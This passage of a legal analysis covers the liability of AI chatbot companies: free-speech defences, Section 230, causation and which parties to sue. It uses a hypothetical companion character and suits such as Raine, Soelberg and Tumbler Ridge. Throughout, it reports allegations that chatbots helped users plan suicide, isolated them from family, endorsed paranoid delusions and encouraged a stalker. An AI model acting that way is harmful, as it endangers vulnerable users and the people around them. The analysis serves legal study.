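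The judge declined to rule for the company on the arguments in front of her, but she did not rule that chatbots have no protection. Courthouse News nevertheless reported in its headline that she had, and Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers helped represent Garcia, declared that the First Amendment does not apply. The company could have raised the defence again once there was evidence of how the model works, but it settled, so *Garcia* leaves the question open.

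Judge Conway's doubts drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate posts. Barrett imagined people who decide what counts as hateful and use an algorithm to find and delete it. The algorithm carries out their choice, which the First Amendment protects. Barrett thought the First Amendment might not protect the deletions if those people used an AI tool to determine what is hateful, because it is less clear that a human made the choice. Judge Conway found Character.AI's output closer to the AI tool example.

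FIRE objects that Barrett wrote only for herself and raised a question without answering it. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, adds that she was discussing decisions about other people's posts, whereas a chatbot produces new words. Its best point is that if the rights at stake belong to users, it shouldn't matter whether the company made an editorial choice. This exposes a gap in the order, because Judge Conway let the company assert its users' rights but then rejected its argument over doubts about the speaker.

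Another reading of her reasoning appears in Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, a repost of a piece by the law professor Jane Bambauer. On this reading, a chatbot's output isn't expressive, because the system gives listeners the expression they want instead of choosing for them. That can't be enough on its own, since a ghostwriter also gives customers what they want, and nobody doubts that a ghostwritten memoir is speech.

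### Whether speech needs a speaker

Nobody in the case argued that a chatbot itself has rights. FIRE attributed the expression to the developers who select training material and reward some answers over others, and to the users whose prompts steer the conversation. EFF, a digital-rights group, made a similar argument in a brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology. Tech Justice Law Project replied that a model strings words together by probability, and that the result lacks the human intention that expression requires.

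Each side is right about some of what Bram says. If he gives a gloomy speech about the sea, the speech is partly the expression of the student who described him, because the student wanted him to talk like that. But when he tells his user to stay away from her sister, no person had that thought, since the student has never heard of the sister and the supplier was trying to train a helpful assistant. FIRE's argument therefore applies better to a character's manner than to any particular piece of advice. It is also risky for a company, because a company that claims it intended the advice can hardly then call it an unforeseeable malfunction.

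But speech may not need a speaker with intent. The Supreme Court looks for an intended message when someone burns a flag or wears an armband, because conduct doesn't count as speech without one. It doesn't normally require proof of one for words. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without relying on any right of the foreign senders. But those senders were people who meant to communicate, and the Court has not decided a case about words that nobody composed.

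FIRE's examples make it very hard to maintain that generated text is never speech. FIRE asks whether a government could forbid AI systems to criticise officials, or make them leave the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, out of their answers to a student's history questions. It also argues that if a model's words were never speech, nobody could sue for defamation over them, as the radio host Mark Walters did.

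The strongest reply to FIRE is to concede this and look at what a listener would lose. A ban on gloomy characters would take away a story that Bram's user values, but she would lose very little if the app had to show her a crisis number when she writes that she wants to die.

### Whether protection would cover missing safeguards

Even if Bram's sentences were fully protected, a claim that the app lacked an age check or a reporting tool might survive. Judge Conway limited Garcia's product claims to defects in the app and excluded the ideas expressed in it. Goldman calls that distinction illusory. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that choosing features is itself expression.

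*Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), a decision by a federal court in Illinois, supports him. The plaintiffs alleged that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive and argued that the defendants could have fixed the defective features without changing any content. The judge was not persuaded, and compared this to saying that a ban on cliffhangers would not change a novel's content. He also suspected that "addictive" simply meant "engaging".

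The comparison with cliffhangers works for features that shape the story, such as the very old literary device of ending every evening in the middle of a tale, but not for an age check, which changes nothing that Bram says to an adult. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring age checks online, so an app can't be defective for lacking one. In June 2025, however, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check their visitors' ages. That ruling concerned sexual material and doesn't settle what a state may require of an app for talking to AI characters, but the blanket prohibition that Goldman described no longer exists.

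A missing crisis filter is harder to classify. If the plaintiff complains that the app let Bram's reply through, an award of damages penalises the reply. If she complains that the app should have done more, such as showing a crisis number or offering to pause the story, the company could have done so without changing the reply. The First Amendment would therefore probably narrow a carefully drafted case without ending it. In a similar suit against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, a widow has argued that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

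### Who provided the words

Section 230 protects an online service from claims that treat it as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by another "information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because partial responsibility is enough, a sentence can have two providers, and a company that is one of them loses its protection for that sentence.

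The leading case on shared responsibility is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), which concerned a roommate-matching website. The company required users to answer discriminatory questions, so it had helped develop the unlawful parts of their profiles and was not protected for them. It was protected for what users wrote in an open "Additional Comments" box, because it gave them no guidance on what to write there. Courts now ask whether a company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful or merely offered a neutral tool.

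Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, applies the test to X, the social network that includes the chatbot Grok. If a user makes a fake war video elsewhere and posts it on X, X is only hosting it and has its best claim to protection. If another user asks Grok whether the video is real and Grok gives the wrong answer, the company's own system has produced new information. Villanueva cites *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* in support. In that case, a federal appeals court refused protection to a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly introduced the errors.

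A companion platform hosts some content and generates the rest. The student's public profile of Bram resembles an ordinary post, so a claim that the operator should have removed it would probably fail. But the operator's system generated Bram's advice about the sister. The student's description and the user's messages influenced that advice, but a company is still responsible for what it creates when other people contribute to it.

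The main counterargument is that a model creates nothing and only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, thinks this should fail whenever a plaintiff can show that a false statement appeared nowhere before the chatbot produced it. She discusses *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, in which a Minnesota solar company alleges that Google's AI summaries showed customers a false claim that the state attorney general had sued it, and that the sources Google's system cited contained no such claim. She also borrows law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people rearrange words they have met before too, and can still be liable for libel.

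The remix argument is more plausible when a chatbot copies a passage word for word or faithfully summarises a web page. It is weakest for companions, because no author in the training data was writing about this user or her sister. Applying Section 230 to Bram's replies might also leave a victim with no human author to sue, whereas someone libelled by a user on a message board can at least try to sue that user. Baughman reported in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended the protection to generated text.

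### The advertising cases

The closest rulings come from suits over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements that used his likeness. P. Casey Pitts, a federal judge in northern California, let the case go ahead. He accepted that optimising an advertisement's appearance to attract more attention could be enough of a contribution to defeat Section 230 immunity.

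*Bouck v. Meta*, decided in the same court on 24 March 2026, went further, because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's software had written some of the false statements. They had lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that a scammer could enter a promise of enormous weekly returns into Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, and the tool would produce new wording, images and videos to promote those returns. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' inspiration, but called the language "still the creation of Meta". By the same reasoning, an operator couldn't deny creating Bram's replies merely because a student had inspired them.

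On the same day, Judge Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over the same kind of fraud. The plaintiffs had focused on Meta's algorithms, which they said spread the advertisements, and he held that Section 230 protects a company that distributes other people's content with neutral tools. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that the law might not cover new material a model produces, as opposed to material it repeats verbatim. Under that reading and *Suddeth*, a companion app that recommends Bram to lonely users would have a possible defence for the recommendation but not for what he says to them.

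In *Bouck*, Meta argued that it didn't know about the fraud because software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. Judge Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to rely on software. Goldman thinks the judge moved too quickly past the hard question of when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge. The answer could matter a great deal to an operator whose guardrail classifier flagged a conversation that no employee read.

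The *Bouck* plaintiffs' success lasted less than three months. On 11 June Judge Seeborg dismissed their case under a 1998 federal law that bars many state-law class actions over false statements connected with the sale of securities. The plaintiffs had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to create the false statements, but the same argument brought their case within the securities law. Another judge ruled the same way in two similar suits in July.

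The March ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of allegations that were never tested. Families who sue companion apps won't have to deal with securities law, but they face a similar conflict. To get past Section 230, they will argue that Bram's words are the company's own, and the company can then reply that the First Amendment protects those words.

### Why a company can't appeal at once

Character Technologies needed Judge Conway's permission to appeal before the case ended, and she refused it. Companies that rely on Section 230 are in much the same position in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Meta appealed without permission after a judge let parts of thousands of social media suits go forward. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that it had no power to hear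 the appeal.

A party can normally appeal only after the whole case is over. Courts make an exception for a ruling that conclusively settles an important issue, if the issue is completely separate from the merits and an appeal after the final judgment would come too late. Meta argued that Section 230 gives companies a right to avoid the lawsuit altogether, which they would lose if the case went to trial. It relied on a clause in Section 230 saying that "no cause of action may be brought" if it conflicts with the section.

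The judges disagreed and read the clause as a rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. They noted that Congress uses explicit words when it wants to spare a defendant the lawsuit itself. They held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, so an appeal after judgment can still protect the company. Meta also failed the other two requirements, because the trial judge had said she might reconsider the issue and because deciding it meant examining what the plaintiffs were complaining about. Another federal appeals court had reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016.

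Unlike *Garcia*, *Forrest* and *Bouck*, this decision binds other judges, but only federal ones in those nine states. It doesn't bind the California state courts that are handling many of the suits against OpenAI. The ruling covers only when a company may appeal, and the appeals court did not consider whether Section 230 covers generated text. It could still have a large practical effect, because a company that loses on Section 230 at the start will usually have to hand over documents and prepare for trial before a higher court reviews that ruling. Many companies will prefer to settle, as Character Technologies did, so it may be years before a suitable case reaches the appeals courts.

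### The suit over Grok's images

The suits over sexual images made with Grok may test Section 230 more directly. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and X users could publicly ask it to edit photographs. The plaintiffs in a class action begun in January 2026 allege that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls but failed to add safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

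KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes the four people now suing under pseudonyms. Three use X and say Grok altered their pictures and posted the results publicly in the first days of January. One had posted a fully clothed photograph and found the altered version the next day. The fourth, who is not alleged to use X, says her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor. Those images did not appear on X. The company restricted the feature on 8 January.

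Both sides have an argument about who provided such an image. xAI can argue that Grok was a neutral tool and that everything unlawful about the result came from the user, who supplied the photograph and the instruction. The plaintiffs can answer that the user supplied only a harmless photograph and a request, and that Grok made the image. Judge Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck* favours the plaintiffs, because he treated Meta's tool as a creator even though the scammers had supplied the dishonest idea. Three of the plaintiffs also have a stronger case than a companion user in one respect, because Grok allegedly both made and published the images of them.

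Judge Pitts, who also decided *Forrest*, declined in September 2026 to pause the suit or transfer it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. His decision concerned where and when the case would proceed, not who created the images. The plaintiffs have yet to prove their allegations. In New York, by contrast, a judge ordered a similar suit moved to Texas and refused in July to delay the transfer, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

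Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March over images that Grok allegedly made from their photographs. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, sees the case as a possible test of Section 230. Two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images in November, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that xAI has itself sued a user in South Carolina, alleging that he made sexual abuse images of children with Grok. That suit fits xAI's interest in treating users as responsible for the images, but xAI may be liable even if the man is too, because Section 230 doesn't protect a company that is partly responsible for creating the content.

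## Proving that the conversation caused the harm

Even if a court treats Bram's words as the company's and rejects its free-speech defence, the plaintiff still has to prove that those words caused an injury. Suppose Bram tells a user to stay away from her sister. The user stops seeing her family and, two months later, attempts suicide. She already had a history of depression. Her lawyers would have to show that she probably wouldn't have made the attempt without Bram's replies, and that the attempt was a foreseeable result of them. They would also have to show that no later event was independent enough for a court to treat it as the cause instead.

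### What counts as a cause

In California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, the plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but not that it was the only cause. Ayanian cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) for this test in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* and expects the negligence claims to depend on causation. Bram's replies, the user's depression and the loss of a job could all be substantial factors in the same attempt. But conduct generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

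This can make it hard to sue over a missing safeguard. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a man blamed doctors for failing to diagnose his wife's cancer in time. A California appeals court held that he couldn't recover damages for mistakes made after her chance of survival had fallen below half. Suppose a crisis message would have prevented 30 of every 100 attempts by users in Bram's position. If courts applied the *Bromme* rule, all 100 plaintiffs could lose, because each could show only a 30% chance that the message would have helped.

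A plaintiff can avoid this problem by blaming what Bram wrote instead of a message the app failed to show. But that claim is more vulnerable to two defences, the First Amendment and the exception for ideas in product liability. A claim about missing safeguards is the safest from those defences, but it may be the hardest to prove.

### Why suicide and crime can break the chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act and therefore as a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. They often treated a third person's crime the same way, because the criminal had chosen to commit it.

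The exceptions mostly cover situations in which that reasoning is weak. A hospital or jail that has custody of someone it knows to be suicidal must take reasonable care to protect them. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a person who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide. If the defendant was only negligent, the court required a mental condition that left the victim unable to control the suicidal impulse. A defendant also generally remains responsible for harm from someone else's crime if the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can still be liable if the stranger steals the guest's belongings.

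OpenAI may find more support in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Pastors had counselled a 24-year-old man who later died by suicide, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a professional. California's Supreme Court held that counsellors who weren't therapists had no such duty, partly because imposing one might discourage people from offering help. An AI companion resembles those pastors more than it resembles a hospital. But many of the chatbot suits allege that the system encouraged the harm, whereas the parents in *Nally* mainly complained of a failure to refer.

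### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) summarises their complaint, and Metz's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death* describes the company's response.

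| Issue | What the parents allege | What OpenAI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's condition | He started with homework, and ChatGPT gradually became his confidant | He told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it |
| ChatGPT's replies | It helped him plan his death and mentioned suicide 1,275 times | It directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times |
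| Other people | It isolated him from his family | He told it that he had asked people for help and that they had ignored him |
| Control | OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, but the company never stopped the conversations | He broke the terms of use |

Adam's history of suicidal thoughts doesn't defeat the claim by itself. Under a long-standing rule, a defendant who injures an unusually vulnerable person is responsible for the full injury, even if a stronger person would have suffered less. The history matters more to the question of whether he would have died without the conversations. OpenAI can argue that his risk was already high, and his parents can answer that he had survived those thoughts for years before he began confiding in ChatGPT.

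The hundred referrals are also evidence against the claim that ChatGPT simply urged Adam towards suicide, but they suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. The referrals and the 1,275 mentions of suicide are hard to interpret without the surrounding messages, since a reply that offers a hotline number may also mention suicide.

OpenAI's argument about its terms is weaker as a complete defence. In a California product case, misuse removes liability only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's terms prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, which suggests that the company foresaw that use. A jury could still find Adam partly at fault and reduce the damages, though California courts generally judge a child's conduct by what is reasonable for someone of the same age and experience. Jay Edelson, the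 family's lawyer, objects that OpenAI is blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act".

### The Soelberg and Adams suits

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court in December. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court later that month. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes both complaints.

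Lyons alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT told Soelberg that he wasn't crazy, that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, and finally that his mother wanted to kill him. She alleges that the deaths wouldn't have happened without this "relationship", and that OpenAI knew of the risks to mentally ill users but rushed or ignored its safety procedures before releasing GPT-4o. The bank alleges that ChatGPT accepted every delusion and built it into a larger story of conspiracies.

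OpenAI's main response in the federal case so far has been procedural. In March 2026 it asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because the state case was so similar. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April, ruling only that the federal case need not wait for the state one. He made no finding about what ChatGPT did or whether it caused either death.

His reasons still show why one conversation can raise two separate questions of causation. Whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death by encouraging paranoia may be a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. A failure-to-warn claim also depends on which risks the company knew or should have known about. OpenAI might have had evidence that an agreeable model was dangerous for suicidal users but none that it could turn a user against a relative.

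The event that might break the chain of causation is another person's crime in Adams's case and his own suicide in Soelberg's. Both estates can argue that a man acting on a delusion wasn't making the kind of free, informed choice that usually breaks the chain. But the more severe Soelberg's illness was before he used ChatGPT, the harder it is to prove that the deaths wouldn't have happened without the chatbot. Lyons's own complaint describes a delusional world that Soelberg "was more than ready to believe", and OpenAI could quote that phrase in its defence.

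### The Florida State University shooting and the duty to warn

In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, a widow alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the attack that killed her husband. According to Law360, OpenAI responds that it couldn't have known his plan and had no duty to warn.

The argument about warning relies on a general rule that nobody has to protect a stranger from someone else's crime without a special relationship to either the stranger or the criminal. That rule applies to bystanders, and California's Supreme Court didn't require a special relationship in *Weirum*, the radio contest case, because the station's own broadcasts had created the danger. Judge Conway applied a similar principle of Florida law in *Garcia*, though her ruling doesn't bind the judge in this case.

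The widow's case is therefore stronger if she can blame ChatGPT's replies as well as OpenAI's silence. She would still have to show that the replies affected what the gunman did. If they contained only general facts that any search engine would have supplied, OpenAI could argue that he would have carried out the same attack without them. That argument would be weaker against evidence that ChatGPT strengthened his resolve, though such evidence would be harder to find.

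The best-known exception to the rule for bystanders concerns therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and nobody warned her before he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. State legislators later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person.

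In the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to a motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI filed the motion weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reported in September that the company had also argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. A Canadian court might not follow the California cases.

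The comparison with therapists has some merit because people confide in chatbots in much the same way, and a company that offers a warm, attentive listener can expect to hear about violence. But a therapist knows a limited number of patients and is trained to judge threats. A chatbot company would have to pick out a few dangerous people among a billion users, so a duty to report every violent remark would mostly produce false alarms and might teach the dangerous users to keep quiet.

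Tumbler Ridge would also be a difficult case under the therapist rule if the shooter never named a victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), California's Supreme Court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. A court could still hold that OpenAI should have told the police, but it would have to go beyond the therapist cases.

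### When the company's own systems had flagged the danger

The Florida argument, that OpenAI had no way of knowing, is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge. According to the families' complaint, quoted by Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". Employees discussed whether to tell the police, and the company banned the account in June 2025 without doing so. Later suits allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to alert the authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this account.

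An automated flag alone is weak evidence that the developer knew of the danger, since most flags may be false alarms. Knowledge is easier to prove if an employee read the conversation, and easier still if the employee recommended action. Even then, the families would have to show that a report in June would probably have led the police to do something that prevented the attack eight months later.

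An anonymous plaintiff suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions about her, wrote false clinical reports portraying her as dangerous, and encouraged him to threaten her. According to her complaint, an automated system deactivated his account in August 2025, but a human reviewer restored it the next day, even though his chat logs included the names of people he was targeting. She also alleges that she reported the abuse and OpenAI did nothing. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation.

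On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a hearing on 6 May and to give the woman's lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He issued the emergency order to prevent possible harm and did not find that OpenAI had caused any. Ordering a company to keep one account closed is easier than deciding what would have happened if it had closed the account months earlier. The woman's case also fits the therapist rule better than Tumbler Ridge does, because she was an identifiable target and says she had contacted the company herself.

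If a flag can help prove that a company knew about a risk, a company might seem safer not monitoring conversations. American law has created this incentive before. In 1991 a federal court held that the online service CompuServe, which didn't review what it carried, wasn't liable for a defamatory newsletter it had no reason to know about. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy moderated posts. Congress passed Section 230 partly so that services wouldn't be punished for moderating, but that protection may not cover text that a company's own model generates.

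Negligence law reduces a company's incentive to avoid looking for users at risk, because it also covers what the company should have known. OpenAI has published its own estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal intent, so it could hardly plead ignorance if it stopped looking for them. Design claims don't require the company to have noticed a particular user either. The incentive is stronger for violence against others, because a duty to warn usually depends on knowing about a specific threat. Courts could weaken it by treating a reasonable review as evidence of care even if it reached the wrong answer, and a decision not to look as possible evidence of carelessness.

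### What chat logs can and cannot prove

A chat log is a more complete record of what the defendant's product did than most injury cases have. It can establish what the model wrote, when, and whether the user or the model first raised a harmful idea. If Bram's user never mentioned avoiding her sister until he suggested it, she has evidence that the idea was his. Rerunning the replies with a safer model could add to that evidence, but nobody can know for certain what she would have done after reading those replies instead.

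Selective use of chat logs by either side is a constant problem. Plaintiffs can quote a shocking reply without the warnings around it. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively and says that ChatGPT refused the shooter more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Without the total number of messages, nobody can tell whether 1,800 refusals were most of the replies to dangerous requests or a small part of them. One harmful answer may also matter more than hundreds of refusals.

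OpenAI adds that after a series of safer replies, the shooter complained about the new version of ChatGPT and said she was switching to another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, a safeguard worked in the sense that it drove her away, but OpenAI's logs can't show what she read elsewhere. They also can't show what a user thought but didn't type, or what friends and relatives said.

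A suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, shows how a chat log can be linked to a user's life outside the chat. Mathias had written on the back of a painting that the flourishing mind suffers in the presence of man. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says that "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three of Mathias's ChatGPT sessions. The shared wording suggests that the conversations influenced how he described his suffering, but it doesn't establish that he would have lived without them.

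### What population studies can add

Lawyers distinguish between general causation, whether a product can cause a kind of injury, and specific causation, whether it injured this person. Chat logs mostly help with specific causation. Population studies help with general causation, and they can sometimes support specific causation if they show a large enough effect.

Suppose that the rate of some injury is $r_1$ among users of a companion app and $r_0$ among otherwise similar people who don't use it. The relative risk is $RR=r_1/r_0$. If the app never prevents the injury, the share of injured users who wouldn't have been hurt without it is at least

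$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1}=\frac{RR-1}{RR}.$$

If there are 3 injuries per 10,000 users and 2 per 10,000 non-users, the relative risk is 1.5 and one third of the users' injuries are attributable to use. If the users' rate is 5 per 10,000, that share rises to 60%. The share exceeds one half when use more than doubles the risk. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit, applying California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, required plaintiffs who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show statistically that it had more than doubled the risk.

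A chatbot can help some people and harm others. Suppose a large group would have had 100 suicides without a chatbot, and the chatbot prevents 30 of them but causes 20 others. The total falls to 90, so the relative risk is 0.9 and the chatbot seems safe on average, even though it caused 20 deaths. A reassuring population study therefore can't defeat a claim supported by strong evidence from an individual chat log, and one terrible log can't show that chatbots harm people on balance.

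The existing studies are far from settling either question. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks in a trial published in 2025. Those who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so people who were already lonelier may have used it more. They didn't measure whether using ChatGPT caused suicide or psychosis, which are too rare for a trial of that size to detect reliably.

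OpenAI's weekly estimates also don't show how many people became suicidal because of ChatGPT. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with a billion users will have many who are already suicidal. The estimates do show that the company could foresee conversations about suicide.

### The coordinated California cases

Much of this evidence will probably come before one judge. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 suits from four California counties in a proceeding called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. His order, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), paused all 12 until another judge took charge. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam Raine's father and First County Bank opposed it. The state's Judicial Council then centralised the cases in San Francisco, according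 to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the eight suits in the original request. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four include claims of negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law counts as a lack of reasonable care. The lawyers' request cites California's ban on deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging suicide. A court that found a company had broken that law could hardly call the suicide an unforeseeable break in the chain of causation. But it would be hard to prove that the company acted deliberately when no employee wrote or read the replies.

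The request also asserts that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". That is a claim of general causation, on which the coordinated cases can share experts and company documents. But coordination doesn't merge the suits, so each family still has to prove what happened in its own case.

Tech Justice Law announced three more cases in San Francisco on 16 October 2026, including the Habib family's. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 suits against the company by early September. Thirty of those were new suits over Tumbler Ridge, which are in federal court and outside the state proceeding. KQED reported on 1 December that the San Francisco families were still fighting over whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. No trial date or ruling on causation in the coordinated cases had emerged by then.

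## Who pays among model suppliers, platforms, founders, creators and users

A plaintiff who can prove that a conversation caused an injury still has to decide whom to sue. In Bram's case the obvious defendant is the platform operator, which assembled the final system prompt, ran the filters and could have reviewed flagged chats. But companion companies are often small, and the parties with more money tend to be less directly involved in the conversation. Megan Garcia therefore sued Google and Character.AI's two founders as well as the company.

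### The model supplier

Garcia's case against Google starts before Character.AI existed. According to Judge Conway's May 2025 order in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Garcia alleges that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. That November they left and founded Character Technologies. Google later provided the chips that ran the company's model. In August 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal to license the model and rehired both men.

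Judge Conway held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as the maker of a component part. In Florida, a company that supplies a part is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the company took a substantial role in building the part into the finished product and thereby made the product defective. Google would not have been a component maker merely because Character Technologies used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have worked without Google's chips. She alleged that the model was defective because its human-like manner led Sewell to read too much into its words.

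The chips are the weakest part of this theory because they affect how quickly Bram replies, not what he says about a sister. The model is a better candidate for a defective part because it produces the human-like manner. A trial would have had to establish whether Character Technologies built on Google's model or developed a new one using published methods.

Judge Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. The judge found knowledge plausible because Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Google had also allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs, whereas in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for terrorists who used its service like everyone else.

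Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. A spokesperson quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* called Google and Character.AI "entirely separate" and denied that Google had created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

Eric Goldman points out on his blog that the judge couldn't yet consider what either company had done about the employees' concerns after 2021. Evidence that they had dealt with those concerns could defeat the claim that Google knew of a defect. He also worries that the component ruling could make any supplier strictly liable for whatever other businesses build with its model, and that suppliers would then withhold their models from other businesses.

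The ruling doesn't necessarily extend that far. A supplier that rents the same general model to thousands of customers hasn't helped to design Bram, so his user would have to show that the model was already defective when the operator received it. She might succeed if training had made the model endorse users' suspicions regardless of the system prompt. If the fault appeared only after the operator had tuned the model for intimacy, she would have a better claim against the operator. The supplier would be more likely to be liable if its engineers had helped with the tuning.

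### The founders

A company is legally separate from its owners, so founders don't normally have to pay its debts. But founders, like employees, are liable for wrongs they personally commit, even at work. An engineer who carelessly removed a crisis filter might be liable along with the company. A court can also "pierce the corporate veil" and treat owner and company as one. In Florida, that requires proof that the owner controlled the company so completely that it had no real independence, that the owner used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse injured the plaintiff.

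In *Garcia*, the founders argued separately that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia conceded that the usual rules for suing people from other states didn't reach them and relied instead on the veil-piercing theory. She alleged that they had personally written much of the model's code, formed the company to bypass Google's safety procedures, and returned to Google leaving only a shell behind. Judge Conway gave her time to gather evidence and let the founders renew their objection after 90 days. The order did not decide whether the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction, although Tech Justice Law Project announced that they were. The order also made no finding that either man was personally at fault.

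Other families could avoid the jurisdiction problem by suing each founder in the state where that founder lives. They would still need to connect each founder to a particular decision. An email in which a founder rejected a proposed crisis check would be far better evidence than the fact that he ran the company.

### Characters that users write

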